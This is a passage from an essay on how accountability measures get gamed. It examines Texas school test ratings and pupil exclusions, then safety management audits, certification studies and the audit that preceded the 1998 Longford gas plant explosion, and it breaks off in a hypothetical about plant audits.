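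Pupils may not try hard on NAEP, which doesn't matter to them, but this should affect the level of their scores more than the gain, because they had no more reason to try in 1994 than in 1998. Differences in content are harder to rule out, because Klein and colleagues did not compare what the two tests covered, though they doubted that reading and mathematics could be so different in Texas from elsewhere.

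They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the TAAS. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the other two, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But a school's average on the TAAS mathematics test had almost no relation to its average on the other mathematics test (a correlation of 0.02). The schools were not a random sample and all came from one part of Texas. With only 20 schools, the true correlation could be about 0.4, which would still be low for two tests of the same subject.

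Klein and colleagues did not know why the results differed so much, but they thought practice aimed narrowly at the TAAS was a plausible explanation. The state published the questions after each test, and the next year's questions looked much like them. In a survey by the education researcher Walt Haney, half the teachers who replied spent more than 30 hours a year preparing pupils for tests. But only about 15 per cent of the teachers he wrote to replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

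Haney (2000), in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, also looked at tests for older students. Between 1994 and 1997, the share who passed all three parts of a Texas college-readiness test fell from 65.2 to 43.3 per cent. A fall that steep probably reflects a change in who took the test or in the pass mark, as well as any change in learning. Texas scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, the college admissions test, also slipped relative to the rest of the country. *Revisiting the Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education* (Haney, 2001) reports that this relative decline remained after allowing for the share of school leavers who took the SAT.

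### How many points came from missing pupils

Haney disclosed at the start of his article that he had been an expert witness for a group that sued Texas over its graduation test and lost. He argued that part of the rise in pass rates was an illusion, because weak pupils had disappeared from the figures. Special education pupils, whom the published pass rate left out, rose from 3.9 per cent of those who took the tenth-grade test in 1994 to 6.3 per cent in 1998. Haney estimated that this accounted for about 2 points of the 20-point rise. He allowed at most another 5 points for pupils who had repeated a year or dropped out before they reached the test, so by his estimates exclusions explained less than half of the rise.

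In *Are Increasing Test Scores in Texas Really a Myth*, Toenjes and Dworkin (2002) replied that Haney's 5 points should have been zero. Haney had tracked missing pupils by dividing the number of eleventh-graders by the number of sixth-graders five years earlier. He took his 5 points from the range within which this ratio had moved during the 1990s, regardless of direction. Toenjes and Dworkin recalculated the ratio from his data for the years in question and found that it had risen from 81.1 eleventh-graders per 100 sixth-graders in 1994 to 83.4 in 1998, so more pupils were reaching the test. If the extra pupils were weak, as Haney assumed, they lowered the pass rate by about 2 points, which cancels the effect of special education.

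The ratio is a crude measure. Migration could hide a rise in dropouts, because a fifteen-year-old who moves to Texas adds an eleventh-grader who was never a Texas sixth-grader. But Toenjes and Dworkin needed only to show that Haney's data did not support his claim, and they did. Their reply does not address NAEP, though. Even when every pupil is present, a pass rate can rise faster than learning if pupils spend the spring practising for that test.

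### What became of the pupils

A NAEP score is still a proxy for what a school does for its pupils. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), Deming, Cohodes and colleagues tracked the college and work outcomes of 887,713 Texas pupils who started ninth grade between 1995 and 1999. Their results include the best evidence that the ratings did some good.

They compared year groups at the same school. The pass rate needed for an acceptable rating rose from 25 per cent in 1995 to 50 per cent in 2000, so a school that could expect 40 per cent to pass was safe at first and at risk later. Deming and colleagues predicted each school's pass rate from its pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores. They kept that prediction fixed, so that only the rising threshold changed the pressure on the school. They did the same for schools with a chance of the higher "recognized"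 rating. The clearest effects were on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade test:

| Effect on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade test | School at risk of the lowest rating | School with a chance of "recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade mathematics on time | +4.7 points | no clear change |
| Newly placed in special education | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
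| Completed a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Yearly earnings at age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

Only about 5 per cent of pupils who had failed an eighth-grade test went on to a bachelor's degree, so 1.3 points is a large gain. When Deming and colleagues also used changes in each school's intake, the gain in mathematics passes shrank to 1.5 points, but most of the gains in college attendance and earnings remained.

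The same ratings helped weak pupils in some schools and hurt them in others, which may be because the schools differed in how many weak pupils they would have had to exempt to change their rating. Schools at risk of the lowest rating had an average of 212 pupils in a year group, and only 56 per cent had passed eighth-grade mathematics. They had too many weak pupils to exempt, so they had to teach them. Their pupils completed more mathematics courses, including some well above the level of the test. Schools within reach of the "recognized" rating averaged 114 pupils in a year group, of whom 84 per cent had passed, so moving a handful into special education could decide the rating. When Deming and colleagues adjusted for special education placement, the harm to weak pupils disappeared. This suggests that placement caused the harm, although schools may have placed pupils who were already likely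 to do badly.

Every school in the study was under the Texas accountability system, so the study cannot show whether Texas would have done better without it. Deming and colleagues cite eight studies of school accountability, in several American states and elsewhere, that found gains on tests without stakes. Accountability pressure can evidently produce learning where a school has no easier way to respond.

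### The 1999 rule

The state education agency had left special education pupils' scores out of the ratings partly so that districts would test these pupils without fear of a bad result. It knew that the exclusion also rewarded schools for placing weak pupils in special education. In 1999, under pressure from disability groups, it began to count all of these pupils' scores.

Labelling pupils as special education no longer helped a school's rating, but keeping weak pupils from sitting the test still could. Suppose a school had 86 ordinary pupils, of whom 71 passed, and 14 special education pupils, of whom 7 would pass. Under the old rule, its pass rate was 71 out of 86, or 82.6 per cent, enough for a "recognized" rating. If all 14 sat the test under the new rule, the rate would fall to 78 per cent and the school would lose the rating. If it exempted three who would fail, it would keep the rating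 with 78 passes out of 97, or 80.4 per cent. The special education committees could still grant such exemptions.

Choi's working paper *Included To Be Excluded* uses state records from 1994 to 2019 to study how schools responded. The rule applied to every school at once, so there were no unaffected schools to compare with, but schools with many special education pupils had more to lose than schools with few. Choi compared how outcomes changed after 1999 in the two kinds of school, a method called difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the rule, outcomes in both would have followed the same trend. To prevent schools' reactions from distorting the comparison, Choi used each school's share of special education pupils from before 1999 and, for the test results, followed only pupils who were already in special education.

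For every extra 10 percentage points in a school's share of special education pupils, these pupils' participation in the test fell by 7 to 10 points, with main estimates of 7.3 in reading and 7.0 in mathematics. Schools mostly kept the weakest pupils out of the test. At an average school, a special education pupil with past scores in the bottom quarter became 36 per cent less likely to take it, compared with 2 per cent for one in the top quarter.

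Meanwhile the average score of special education pupils rose by about 0.1 standard deviations for the same 10 points, because the weakest pupils were no longer included in the average. Choi compared each pupil's results with that pupil's own earlier results and found no improvement. An official who saw only the averages would have concluded that the new rule had made schools teach these pupils better.

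Later outcomes were worse too. Choi followed 293,739 special education pupils from ninth grade. For each extra 10 points in their high school's share, their graduation rate fell by 0.7 points and their employment rate at ages 25 to 29 by 1.2 points. Their yearly earnings fell by $309, or 2.8 per cent. The losses were concentrated among pupils with low past scores. These pupils also became 2.5 points more likely to drop out before tenth grade, the only year when high school pupils took the rated test.

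A ten-point difference between schools is large. Choi's figures imply that the special education share was only about 6 points higher in the top quarter of schools than in the bottom quarter, so the typical effects were a little over half as large. The records cover only Texas, so a former pupil working in Oklahoma counts as unemployed. The long-run results also do not isolate the missed test as the cause. A school may teach a pupil less if it does not expect to test them, or the pupil may notice this and leave, and Choi could not observe either directly.

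The committees sat in individual schools, but test participation was more closely related to the district's share of special education pupils than to the school's. A school with few such pupils tended to exempt more of them if its district had many. Choi takes this as a sign that district leaders were behind many of the exemptions. Committees settling doubtful cases in their own school's favour would not explain this pattern on their own.

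### The ban of 2001 and the El Paso scheme

In 2001 the state banned most exemptions for special education pupils and introduced an alternative test for them, whose results did not count towards the rating. Committees could now send pupils they had been exempting to the alternative test, with the same effect on the school's pass rate. Outright exemptions fell to about 8 per cent of special education pupils, but according to Choi participation in the main test did not recover. The alternative test counted towards the rating from 2004, and its pass marks were low because the committees set them.

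An easier test can be the right one for a child with a serious disability, and its results give parents information that an exemption does not. But schools also gained from giving it to children who could have managed the ordinary test.

In El Paso the district mostly left special education alone and changed pupils' grade levels instead. By then a federal law modelled on the Texas system had made tenth-grade results decisive for high schools. The superintendent, Lorenzo García, had a contract that paid bonuses for good results. Under him, staff kept pupils who had transferred from Mexico, and others who seemed likely to fail, out of tenth grade at test time. They held some back in ninth grade and moved others straight to eleventh. The federal law required schools to test at least 95 per cent of their pupils, but pupils outside tenth grade did not count as missing from the tenth-grade test.

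After complaints in 2010, the state agency carried out two desk audits and cleared the district. The auditors did not interview students, and a file that puts a sixteen-year-old in ninth grade looks the same whether he failed his courses or someone placed him there to keep him from taking the test. A federal investigation uncovered the scheme. García pleaded guilty in 2012 and was sentenced to three and a half years in prison for the scheme and for steering a contract to his mistress.

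Haney had suspected that schools across Texas were holding pupils back to improve their results. He calculated that by the end of the 1990s, 25 to 30 per cent of Black and Hispanic pupils were repeating ninth grade, against 10 per cent of White pupils. The judge in the graduation-test case found too little evidence that schools did this to improve their results. The share of pupils repeating the grade had also begun to rise in the early 1980s, before the TAAS existed. The El Paso case proves that one district did it, but doesn't explain the statewide figures.

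The 1999 and 2001 reforms achieved their immediate aims. The share of pupils in special education began to fall once the label stopped protecting school ratings, and the ban reduced outright exemptions. But both reforms left the decision with people who benefited when a weak pupil's score wasn't counted, and they still had a lawful way to exclude it. The new method could also be worse for the pupil. In 1998, a school gaming the ratings could give a struggling boy a special education label and still let him take the test. After 1999, it had to keep him from taking the test, and if Choi is right, some of those pupils lost a diploma and later a job.

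Klein and colleagues had suggested a different fix in 2000. States could judge schools by a separate test, given by outsiders to a sample of pupils, and occasionally check gains on the main test against another one. A state that did this would not need to guess the next way of leaving pupils out. But it would have to choose the sample by age rather than by grade, or the sample would also leave out El Paso's missing tenth-graders.

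## Safety management audits in South Australia

Large employers in South Australia had to pass safety audits to keep the right to insure themselves, and losing that right could cost an employer millions of dollars a year. The auditors looked more at how an employer managed safety than at how many of its workers got hurt. In *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011), Blewett and O'Keeffe argue that these audits had become a ritual, and that preparing for them distracted employers from making workplaces safer. They give telling examples but no injury figures. The best figures come from the United States, where workplaces that earned a certificate for their safety management went on to have about 20 per cent fewer injuries and illnesses than similar workplaces without one.

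### What an employer stood to lose

Workers' compensation pays the lost wages and medical bills of people who are hurt at work. Most employers in South Australia pay premiums to a state scheme, which pays the claims. A large employer may get permission to pay its own workers' claims instead, which is called self-insurance. This saves money if the claims cost less than the premiums would have.

Suppose an employer has a payroll of $200 million and would owe the scheme 3 per cent of it, or $6 million a year. If its own claims cost $3 million a year to pay and administer, it saves $3 million a year by self-insuring. It can then afford to hire several people whose only job is to get it through the audit.

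To keep the right to self-insure, an employer had to satisfy the state's workers' compensation authority that it managed safety well. The authority's Performance Standards for Self-Insurers set requirements for the employer's *safety management system*. This is the set of policies, procedures and records by which an employer manages health and safety at work. HWCA's *National self-insurer OHS management system audit tool*, which a group of workers' compensation regulators produced for use across Australia, lists the parts of such a system, including structure, planning, responsibilities, communications, practices, procedures, tools and resources. An auditor could find some evidence of each without leaving the office.

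South Australia's standards also had some influence on the first national audit tool. According to the *WHS Self-Insurer Audit Tool User Guide* (2025), the tool's developers based its content on two Australian and New Zealand standards, but also considered South Australia's standards, the New South Wales audit tool and another tool called SafetyMAP. They also asked self-insured employers for their views, so the firms that would be audited had a say in what the tool covered.

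The authority decided who could self-insure, so an employer could not avoid an unfavourable decision by finding a more lenient assessor. But employers also commission their own safety audits from staff or consultants, and for these they choose and pay the auditor.

### Why regulators did not simply count injuries

Injury rates are an obvious way to check how safe an employer is, but they vary by chance. If a factory with 500 workers averages ten injuries a year over the long run, luck alone will move the yearly count between about 5 and 16, even if nothing about the factory changes. A manager who has 14 injuries one year and 6 the next can announce that injuries have more than halved, and may sincerely credit the new safety posters. Injury counts also miss slow harm, such as lung disease from silica dust or asbestos, which may appear decades later.

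Injury counts can also depend on who does the counting. *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2015) examined the records of six manufacturers in an Iranian province. The companies' own registers showed an average of 5.83 injuries a year for every 100 employees, while the official rate for the province, across all industries, was 0.23. Some of this gap is genuine, because manufacturing is more dangerous than most work. The paper also suggests that some employees may have had a different insurer and that the rules did not oblige companies to report every injury. Still, a 25-fold difference is a reason to be cautious about basing decisions on injury counts. This is a particular problem with self-insured employers, because they handle their own workers' claims and would have a reason to discourage them if their licences depended on a low count.

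Auditing the safety management system avoids some of these problems. Before anyone loses a finger in a press, an auditor can discover that nobody inspects its guards. But this helps only if employers with better systems have safer workplaces and auditors can tell which systems are better.

By 2005, safety audits were already widely used in Canada and abroad, but it was not well established whether two auditors would give the same workplace the same result, or whether workplaces that did better in audits had lower injury rates. Bigelow and Robson (2005) looked at these questions, among others, in *Occupational Health and Safety Management Audit Instruments*. They had hoped to carry out a full systematic review for the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research body, but found too little evidence and wrote a narrative review instead.

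### Five ways for a safety audit to fail

Safety audits can fail in some of the same ways as financial audits. Blewett and O'Keeffe list honest errors, deliberate fraud, and undue influence on the auditor through money or personal relationships. They add five failures they had identified in safety auditing, most of which can occur even when everybody is honest.

**Workers are left out.** The people who do a job usually know the most about its dangers, but an audit can proceed almost entirely between the auditor and management. Even trying to prove that workers take part can make them take part less. Blewett and O'Keeffe give the example of toolbox meetings, short talks in which a crew goes over the hazards of the work ahead. Employers began keeping minutes to show auditors that the meetings took place, and workers then spoke less.

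Few people want to be on record telling a foreman that his scaffolding is unstable. An auditor cannot learn from the minutes what nobody said, and interviews help only if the employer does not choose whom the auditor meets. Bigelow and Robson therefore list how auditors select interviewees among the factors that may affect an audit's accuracy.

**Staff produce paperwork for the audit.** Blewett and O'Keeffe describe a locked storeroom full of safety folders. The folders could still serve an auditor, but a fitter who wanted to check how to shut off a pump would first have had to find the key. Documents written to show an auditor that a procedure addresses every requirement and carries a signature and a review date also tend to be bad for a fitter who wants to know which valve to close.

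A determined auditor could catch this failure quite easily by asking the fitter to produce the procedure. Several of the writers Bigelow and Robson reviewed stressed the need for interviews and observation for this purpose. Looking at more documents would not help, because the storeroom contained plenty of them.

Many audits produce a score that managers can compare with last year's or with another site's. Blewett and O'Keeffe describe how the employer then starts to manage the score, which they call goal displacement, in the same sense as Merton. Allford's *The process safety audit* takes up their criticism from the perspective of the European process industries, and points to rewards that depend on audit scores, both for individuals and for sites.

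A total score can also hide the thing that matters most. Bigelow and Robson report the worry that badly chosen weights may mask serious problems or exaggerate minor ones. The following scores, which are invented, show how:

| Part of the audit | Maximum | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and records | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Training | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Controls on dangerous machinery | 15 | 0 | 15 |
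| Total | 100 | 85 | 80 |

Site A scores higher than site B although it has no controls on its dangerous machinery. If the manager of site B has a bonus that depends on beating site A, the easiest way to earn it is to complete the missing records. The manager of site A would gain 15 points by fixing the machinery, but doesn't need them to pass if the pass mark is 75.

Blewett and O'Keeffe found that audit criteria could take the place of the safety management system they were meant to check. Regulators write the criteria for auditors who have to visit hospitals, foundries and councils, so the criteria have to be general. An employer is supposed to work out what could hurt its own people and build a system to prevent it, which an auditor then compares with the criteria. An employer that instead creates something to satisfy each item on the auditor's list will have a policy on everything listed,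 but may have nothing on a hazard that is peculiar to its own site and therefore not on the list.

Which list the employer uses also matters. The Institute for Work & Health's *OHS management audits differ in what they assess and how* reports that researchers in Ontario sorted 17 safety audits into five types. These ranged from audits that checked only legal compliance to comprehensive ones that also covered a full range of good practices and the management system. Two employers could therefore both pass a safety audit after very different examinations. If each had designed its safety system around its audit, they would now manage safety differently for reasons unrelated to their hazards.

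**Auditors lack independence or skill.** Consultants who advise an employer on its safety system and later audit it are judging their own work. Others may be lenient to win future contracts, or harsh to sell a remedy. Staff auditors know the workplace better but, as Bigelow and Robson note, often have a greater conflict of interest. Wassenaar (2024), in *Twice as likely to die*, a student's article on safety auditing in New Zealand, cites Blewett and O'Keeffe, among others, as advising that auditors should not be involved in consulting for the employer or in its previous audits. She adds that this may be difficult in a small country with few skilled auditors.

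Auditors' lack of skill probably contributes to the other failures. Safety law leaves much to interpretation, and an auditor has to understand the work to judge whether an employer has done enough about a particular danger. Auditors who don't understand it can still check that a risk assessment exists and that somebody signed it, so they will ask for documents, and employers will supply them.

### A paper without a sample

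Blewett and O'Keeffe's conceptual paper draws on their own practice and on earlier literature. It has no defined sample of workplaces and does not compare employers that faced audits with employers that did not. Its examples show that these failures occur, but not how often they occur or whether workers would have been safer if the audits had stopped.

The paper may make auditing look worse than it is, because a storeroom of locked folders is more memorable than a repaired handrail. It also leaves out what the employers would have done with the time they spent on audits. Some might have used it to address real hazards, but others might have done less about safety. Similarly, Texas schools at risk of the lowest rating might have taught weak pupils less without the pressure of the ratings.

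On the other hand, the failures are consistent with one another and show how Power's argument about making organisations auditable applies in a workplace. The toolbox meeting is the strongest example because it shows that recording the outcome made it worse. In most of the others, the audit might only have wasted money.

They recommend instead a participatory review, in which workers and managers examine together how well their arrangements keep people healthy and safe, without reducing the answer to a score. This addresses the lack of worker involvement and removes the number that managers had been chasing. Workers who have just explained why a procedure doesn't work also have little reason to value paperwork saying that it does.

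The authority that grants self-insurance would find such a review much harder to use. It has to decide whether an employer keeps a right worth millions of dollars, and be able to defend that decision to an employer that loses the right. Scores make this easier, or at least appear to. If the participatory review decided the licence, workers would probably stop being candid, because their jobs might depend on what they said. The review seems better suited to finding problems than to deciding who may self-insure, so an employer might need both the review and a stricter outside inspection for licensing.

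### What auditors ask employers to fix

One way to test the criticism is to look at what changes after an audit. An auditor who finds a fault usually issues a *corrective action*, an instruction to put it right. If a forklift reverses across a walkway, the action might be to build a barrier or to update the forklift procedure. If most actions changed only documents, employers could complete all of them and leave their workplaces as dangerous as before.

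For *Audit Masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined 327 corrective actions to see what kinds of problem auditors had tried to correct. They concluded, as the paper's subtitle states, that audits provide comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems. Peter Bateman wrote in the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard* that the study had found audits were not effective at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster. Wassenaar cites the study, with others, to support the claim that general criteria can lead to corrective actions that do not address an employer's actual problems.

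This is better evidence than a collection of anecdotes because it starts from what auditors wrote in the ordinary course of their work, but it has gaps. A workplace sometimes needs a document corrected. If an emergency plan sends people to an exit that builders have since bricked up, correcting the plan could save lives. More importantly, a list of corrective actions leaves out any hazards that auditors failed to mention. A site with sound machinery and untidy records should produce a list that is mostly about records. To show that auditors had missed serious problems, someone would have to inspect the same sites independently and compare the two lists. The lists also can't be used to tell whether people were hurt less often.

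Wassenaar draws remedies from the study that resemble Blewett and O'Keeffe's. Auditors should watch the work, talk to groups of workers, and compare what they learn with the procedures. Several audits, each on a particular theme, may also find more than a single general audit does. An employer could adopt these changes without giving up audits.

Wassenaar tries to judge auditing by deaths at work. Between 2016 and 2022, New Zealand had about 23 work-related deaths a year for every million people of working age, against about 11 in Australia and 3 in the United Kingdom. New Zealand had made company directors and other officers responsible for checking on safety, and many firms used audits to do so. But the comparison provides almost no evidence about audits, because the countries have different industries and all three use safety audits of some kind. A single volcanic eruption during tourist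 visits caused 22 of New Zealand's 110 deaths in 2019. Wassenaar acknowledges that many things affect safety and that the link between the officers' duty and outcomes needs more research.

### Certified workplaces in the United States

The most serious challenge to Blewett and O'Keeffe comes from a study of OHSAS 18001, an international standard for safety management systems. Certifying bodies developed it from a British standard and published it in 1999. Companies seeking a certificate hire a certifying body to audit them against the standard. Like the South Australian audits, OHSAS 18001 covered processes and procedures and set no maximum injury rate. If such audits were only a ritual, certified workplaces should have been no safer as a result.

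Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, combined records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifying bodies with injury data for individual workplaces from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Certification was associated with 20 per cent fewer injury and illness cases overall, and 24 per cent fewer cases in which the injured person had to change jobs or do restricted work.

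A simple comparison could not have produced these estimates, because certified workplaces were already safer. Viswanathan and colleagues found that the standard attracted workplaces with fewer injuries than comparable ones that stayed out. Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that certification really does cut cases by 20 per cent, and that cases everywhere are also falling by 10 per cent for other reasons:

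| | Cases before | Cases after |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces that never seek a certificate | 1,000 | 900 |
| Workplaces that become certified | 800 | 576 |

Without certification, the certified group's 800 cases would have fallen by a tenth to 720. They fell to 576, so certification reduced cases by 20 per cent. Comparing the two groups afterwards would overstate this reduction as 36 per cent, and comparing the certified group with its own past would overstate it as 28 per cent.

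To deal with this, the researchers first used propensity score matching, which estimates how likely each workplace was to become certified, based on its known characteristics. It then compares certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to become certified. The researchers also used difference-in-differences, the method Choi applied to Texas schools. Together, these methods remove the effect of any lasting difference between the groups and of any trend they share.

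Matching cannot correct for differences that the data do not record, such as a manager's attitude to safety. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might replace a plant's worst machines and apply for a certificate in the same year. Injuries would fall because of the new machines, but the data would show only that the plant became certified and then got safer.

The injury data also come from employers. A certified firm may become more reluctant to record minor injuries because it wants to protect its reputation, which would exaggerate the benefit. But a firm with a new safety management system may also record injuries it used to overlook, which would hide some of the benefit. The fall in cases of restricted work is mildly reassuring. Employers sometimes bring injured workers back on light duties so that their injuries don't count as lost time, and that would have made these cases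 more common. However, the fall doesn't rule out the possibility that some employers left injuries out of their records entirely.

A company choosing a supplier wants to know whether a certified factory is likely to be safer, and it hardly matters whether the certificate caused the difference. *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance*, an earlier version of the study, distinguishes these two questions and concludes that certification both identifies safer workplaces and makes them safer. A regulator considering whether to require certification should care only about the second effect, and should expect it to be smaller in firms that never wanted a certificate.

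This may be compatible with locked storerooms and silent toolbox meetings, partly because a 20 per cent reduction in injuries is hard to notice at a single workplace. At the factory that averages ten injuries a year, it means two fewer, and chance alone moves the yearly count by more than that. People who worked there could see the paperwork but not the benefit. Blewett and O'Keeffe could therefore have described every workplace accurately and still have been unable to tell whether the audits reduced injuries.

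The two papers also study different situations. The American workplaces volunteered, and the estimate covers the period after certification, which may include the year they first wrote down the hazards and bought the missing guards. South Australian employers had to keep passing audits to protect an existing saving. The first audit could plausibly produce most of the benefit, with later ones becoming ritual. The American average could also hide many workplaces where certification was only a ritual. If certification cut injuries by 40 per cent at half of a group of similar workplaces and had no effect at the rest, the average reduction would still be 20 per cent.

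### Six companies in Iran

Ghahramani and Summala reached a less favourable result for the same standard. They compared three certified Iranian companies with three uncertified ones from 1999 to 2009. Only one of the certified companies had a clear fall in its injury rate:

| Certified company | Year of certification | Injuries per 100 employees a year, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2002 | 15.90 | 4.89 |
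| 2 | 2007 | 4.11 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 2002 | 3.11 | 3.24 |

Across all six companies, injuries were not significantly lower in certified years than in uncertified ones. Even company 1's success is doubtful, because its injury rate had already dropped from 20.3 in 1999 to 15.9 in 2001, before it was certified. The rate at one uncertified company fell from 11.7 in 2000 to 1.0 in 2009. The researchers also suspected that departments failed to report some injuries to the safety office, and that companies may have deliberately left some out, especially after certification.

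Six companies are too few to detect an effect of the size reported in the American study, so this does not contradict it. Company 2 averaged between eight and nine injuries a year. A 20 per cent reduction would be fewer than two injuries, while chance would typically move the count by about three in either direction. Ghahramani and Summala conclude that the standard "is not a guarantee of improved safety", which is true even if certificates reduce injuries by 20 per cent on average.

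The earlier research they review is also mixed. The European Agency for Safety and Health at Work followed 11 companies that introduced safety management systems, and accidents fell in five and rose in one. Eisner and Leger found in 1988 that the International Safety Rating System, a scored audit, had not improved safety or reduced the death rate in South African mines. This finding is closer to Blewett and O'Keeffe's complaint than anything in the American data, because it concerns a scored audit and is based partly on deaths, which are harder to leave out of a register than sprains.

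ISO 45001, published in 2018, has since replaced OHSAS 18001 and quickly became the third most popular management system standard in the world. Viswanathan and colleagues call their results promising evidence for the new standard, but their data end two years before it was published. ISO 45001 puts more weight on consulting workers, which might answer Blewett and O'Keeffe's first criticism, but might equally lead organisations just to produce more meeting minutes.

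The American study counts the common injuries and illnesses that employers record, such as cuts, falls and strained backs. A safety management system could prevent a fifth of these without changing the chance of an explosion, which has other causes and is too rare to affect the average. Allford notes that critics faulted auditing after two disasters in 2005, at the Texas City refinery in the United States and the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Doubts about auditing had also arisen in 1998, when the Longford gas plant in Victoria exploded six months after passing an audit.

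## The Longford gas plant, audited six months before it exploded

On 25 September 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, in Victoria, Australia, killed two workers, Peter Wilson and John Lowery, and injured eight others. Esso was the state's only gas supplier, so Victoria went without gas for about two weeks. The outage affected about 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost roughly $1.3 billion, according to *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*, a page from the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience (AIDR).

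In March and April of that year, auditors for Esso's American parent, Exxon, had reported favourably on how Esso managed safety. They did not notice that Esso had never carried out a standard hazard study of the part of the plant that later exploded, although it had budgeted for the study four years in a row.

### Warm oil and cold steel

The explosion happened in gas plant 1, which dated from 1969 and was the oldest of the three at Longford. The plant used a light oil, similar to kerosene, to absorb propane and other heavy hydrocarbons from raw gas. The oil absorbed them when cold and released them when hot, so it circulated between cold and hot vessels. The hot oil warmed a steel heat exchanger called GP905, which normally ran at about 100°C.

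By the morning of the accident, according to the Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery* (2002), an unusual amount of cold liquid had condensed from the gas, and some had probably spilled into the oil circuit. At about 8.20 the pumps that circulated the oil shut down. Operators could not restart them, and cold liquid kept flowing through the heat exchanger GP905. By 9.30 the exchanger had cooled to about −48°C, cold enough to make its steel brittle.

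A neighbouring heat exchanger had begun to leak, and staff decided to warm it by restarting the oil flow. They started a pump shortly after noon. Hot oil entered GP905 and warmed part of the cold metal faster than the rest. At about 12.25 a weld cracked and the vessel burst. The escaping vapour drifted about 170 metres to heaters with open flames and caught fire.

To prevent this, an auditor would have had to discover that losing the warm oil could make the steel brittle and that staff didn't know it. The Royal Commission that investigated the disaster concluded that operators should have shut off the flow of cold liquid once the pumps would not restart. The people working on the leak had more than 200 years' combined experience at Longford, but the Commission found that none had recognised the hazard. The judge who later sentenced Esso for safety offences mentioned one exception, a Navy-trained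 maintenance fitter who saw the ice on the equipment and left just before the explosion.

### A clean bill of health

Esso ran Longford under a safety management system called the Operations Integrity Management System, or OIMS. It had eleven elements, including risk assessment, training and the investigation of incidents. The last required a check on how well Esso was meeting the system's expectations, which was the purpose of the 1998 audit. The auditors concluded that Esso had applied OIMS successfully and that its managers were closely involved.

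Exxon was checking its own subsidiary, and nothing outside the company seems to have depended on the result. Victoria did not yet require a plant like Longford to convince a regulator that it had identified and controlled its major hazards.

Hopkins (2003), in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, writes that the audit found Esso in good order and gave its board no bad news. He adds that "any audit which conveys only good news is a bad audit". This is a little too strong as a rule, because a site could really be in good order. But a board that hears of no serious problems at a 29-year-old gas plant should probably ask what the auditors looked at.

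According to Hopkins, the auditors examined Esso's system for reporting incidents but did not notice that staff weren't using it to report major process upsets, even when a plant had shut down. They also overlooked the missing hazard study.

### The study that never took place

The missing study was a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant piece by piece and uses a list of guide words to ask what could go wrong. Esso's guide words included "no flow", "low temperatures" and "high level", and all three conditions occurred on the day of the explosion.

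Esso did HAZOPs on its other two gas plants in 1994. It budgeted for one on gas plant 1 every year from 1995 to 1998 but never carried it out. Hopkins says Esso put it off because of the cost, while the Commission found no satisfactory explanation.

The plan to do the study also weakened another check. Esso assessed the risks of gas plant 1 in 1994, but it expected a HAZOP the following year, so the assessment concentrated on equipment failures and operator error and left out process hazards. The next assessment was due in 1997, but in 1996 Esso replaced the three-year cycle for its riskiest sites with a five-year cycle for all sites, which postponed the assessment to 1999. An auditor could have seen a recent risk assessment, a schedule for the next one and a budget for a HAZOP, although nobody had looked for the hazard that later caused the explosion.

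The Commission thought it "inconceivable" that a HAZOP would not have revealed factors that contributed to the accident. This may be too confident. In 1997 a narrower study of a plant modification found that cold liquid could spill into the oil circuit, but dismissed this as insignificant without examining its effect on the vessels downstream. A full HAZOP would have had to consider those vessels, so it would have had a much better chance of finding the danger, but the people doing it could still have misjudged what they found.

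### Looking after the system

Witnesses told the Commission that OIMS was world class. The Commission accepted that this might be true of its guidelines, but not of how Esso ran it. Clarke (2000) reports in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998* that the system consisted of some 140 manuals and documents. The Commission called it repetitive and circular, and thought that its administration had tended to become an activity in its own right, divorced from work in the field. The criticism, as summarised by Clarke, who worked for the safety consultancy Det Norske Veritas, matches Merton's description of goal displacement: OIMS had become an end in itself, so that people took improving the system to mean improving safety.

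The operating manual for gas plant 1 was one of the system's controlled documents. It had no instructions for what to do if the warm oil stopped flowing, or for shutting down or starting up the plant. An auditor who checked only that the manual was in the control room, with the right approvals, could have passed it.

Esso had also reduced its rate of lost-time injuries, those that keep someone off work, to almost zero. Hopkins argues that this success drew attention away from the plant. Staff reported events that might have hurt someone, such as a fall, but not disturbances in the process. On 28 August, four weeks before the explosion, the warm oil stopped flowing and ice formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch. The plant survived, and nobody filed a report. The Commission thought a report would probably have revealed the danger. The audit took place before this near miss, but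 the auditors could have asked why staff filed so few reports of process disturbances.

Staff can also soften bad news before it reaches senior managers, which Allford cites as an early sign that a company's safety culture is deteriorating. But this cannot explain the two failures that Hopkins describes, because the auditors had not noticed either problem. There is better evidence of softening after the explosion, when Exxon's own investigators called the lack of a detailed HAZOP a contributing factor in their draft report but left this out of the final version. They did not return to Australia for the Commission's hearings, and no witness explained the omission.

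### The trouble with studying only disasters

After the disasters at Texas City and Buncefield, investigators also criticised the earlier safety audits. According to Allford, the Texas City audits concentrated on legal compliance and on whether the required management systems were in place. The Buncefield audits did not test whether the systems were any good or whether anyone used them. Longford and these two cases don't show that safety audits fail to prevent disasters, because even very good audits would not prevent every one.

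In a hypothetical group of 1,000 plants, 100 have a hidden fault that gives each of them a 10 per cent chance of exploding over the next ten years. Auditors visit every plant, and the owners repair every fault the auditors find. A plant whose fault the auditors miss passes the audit.

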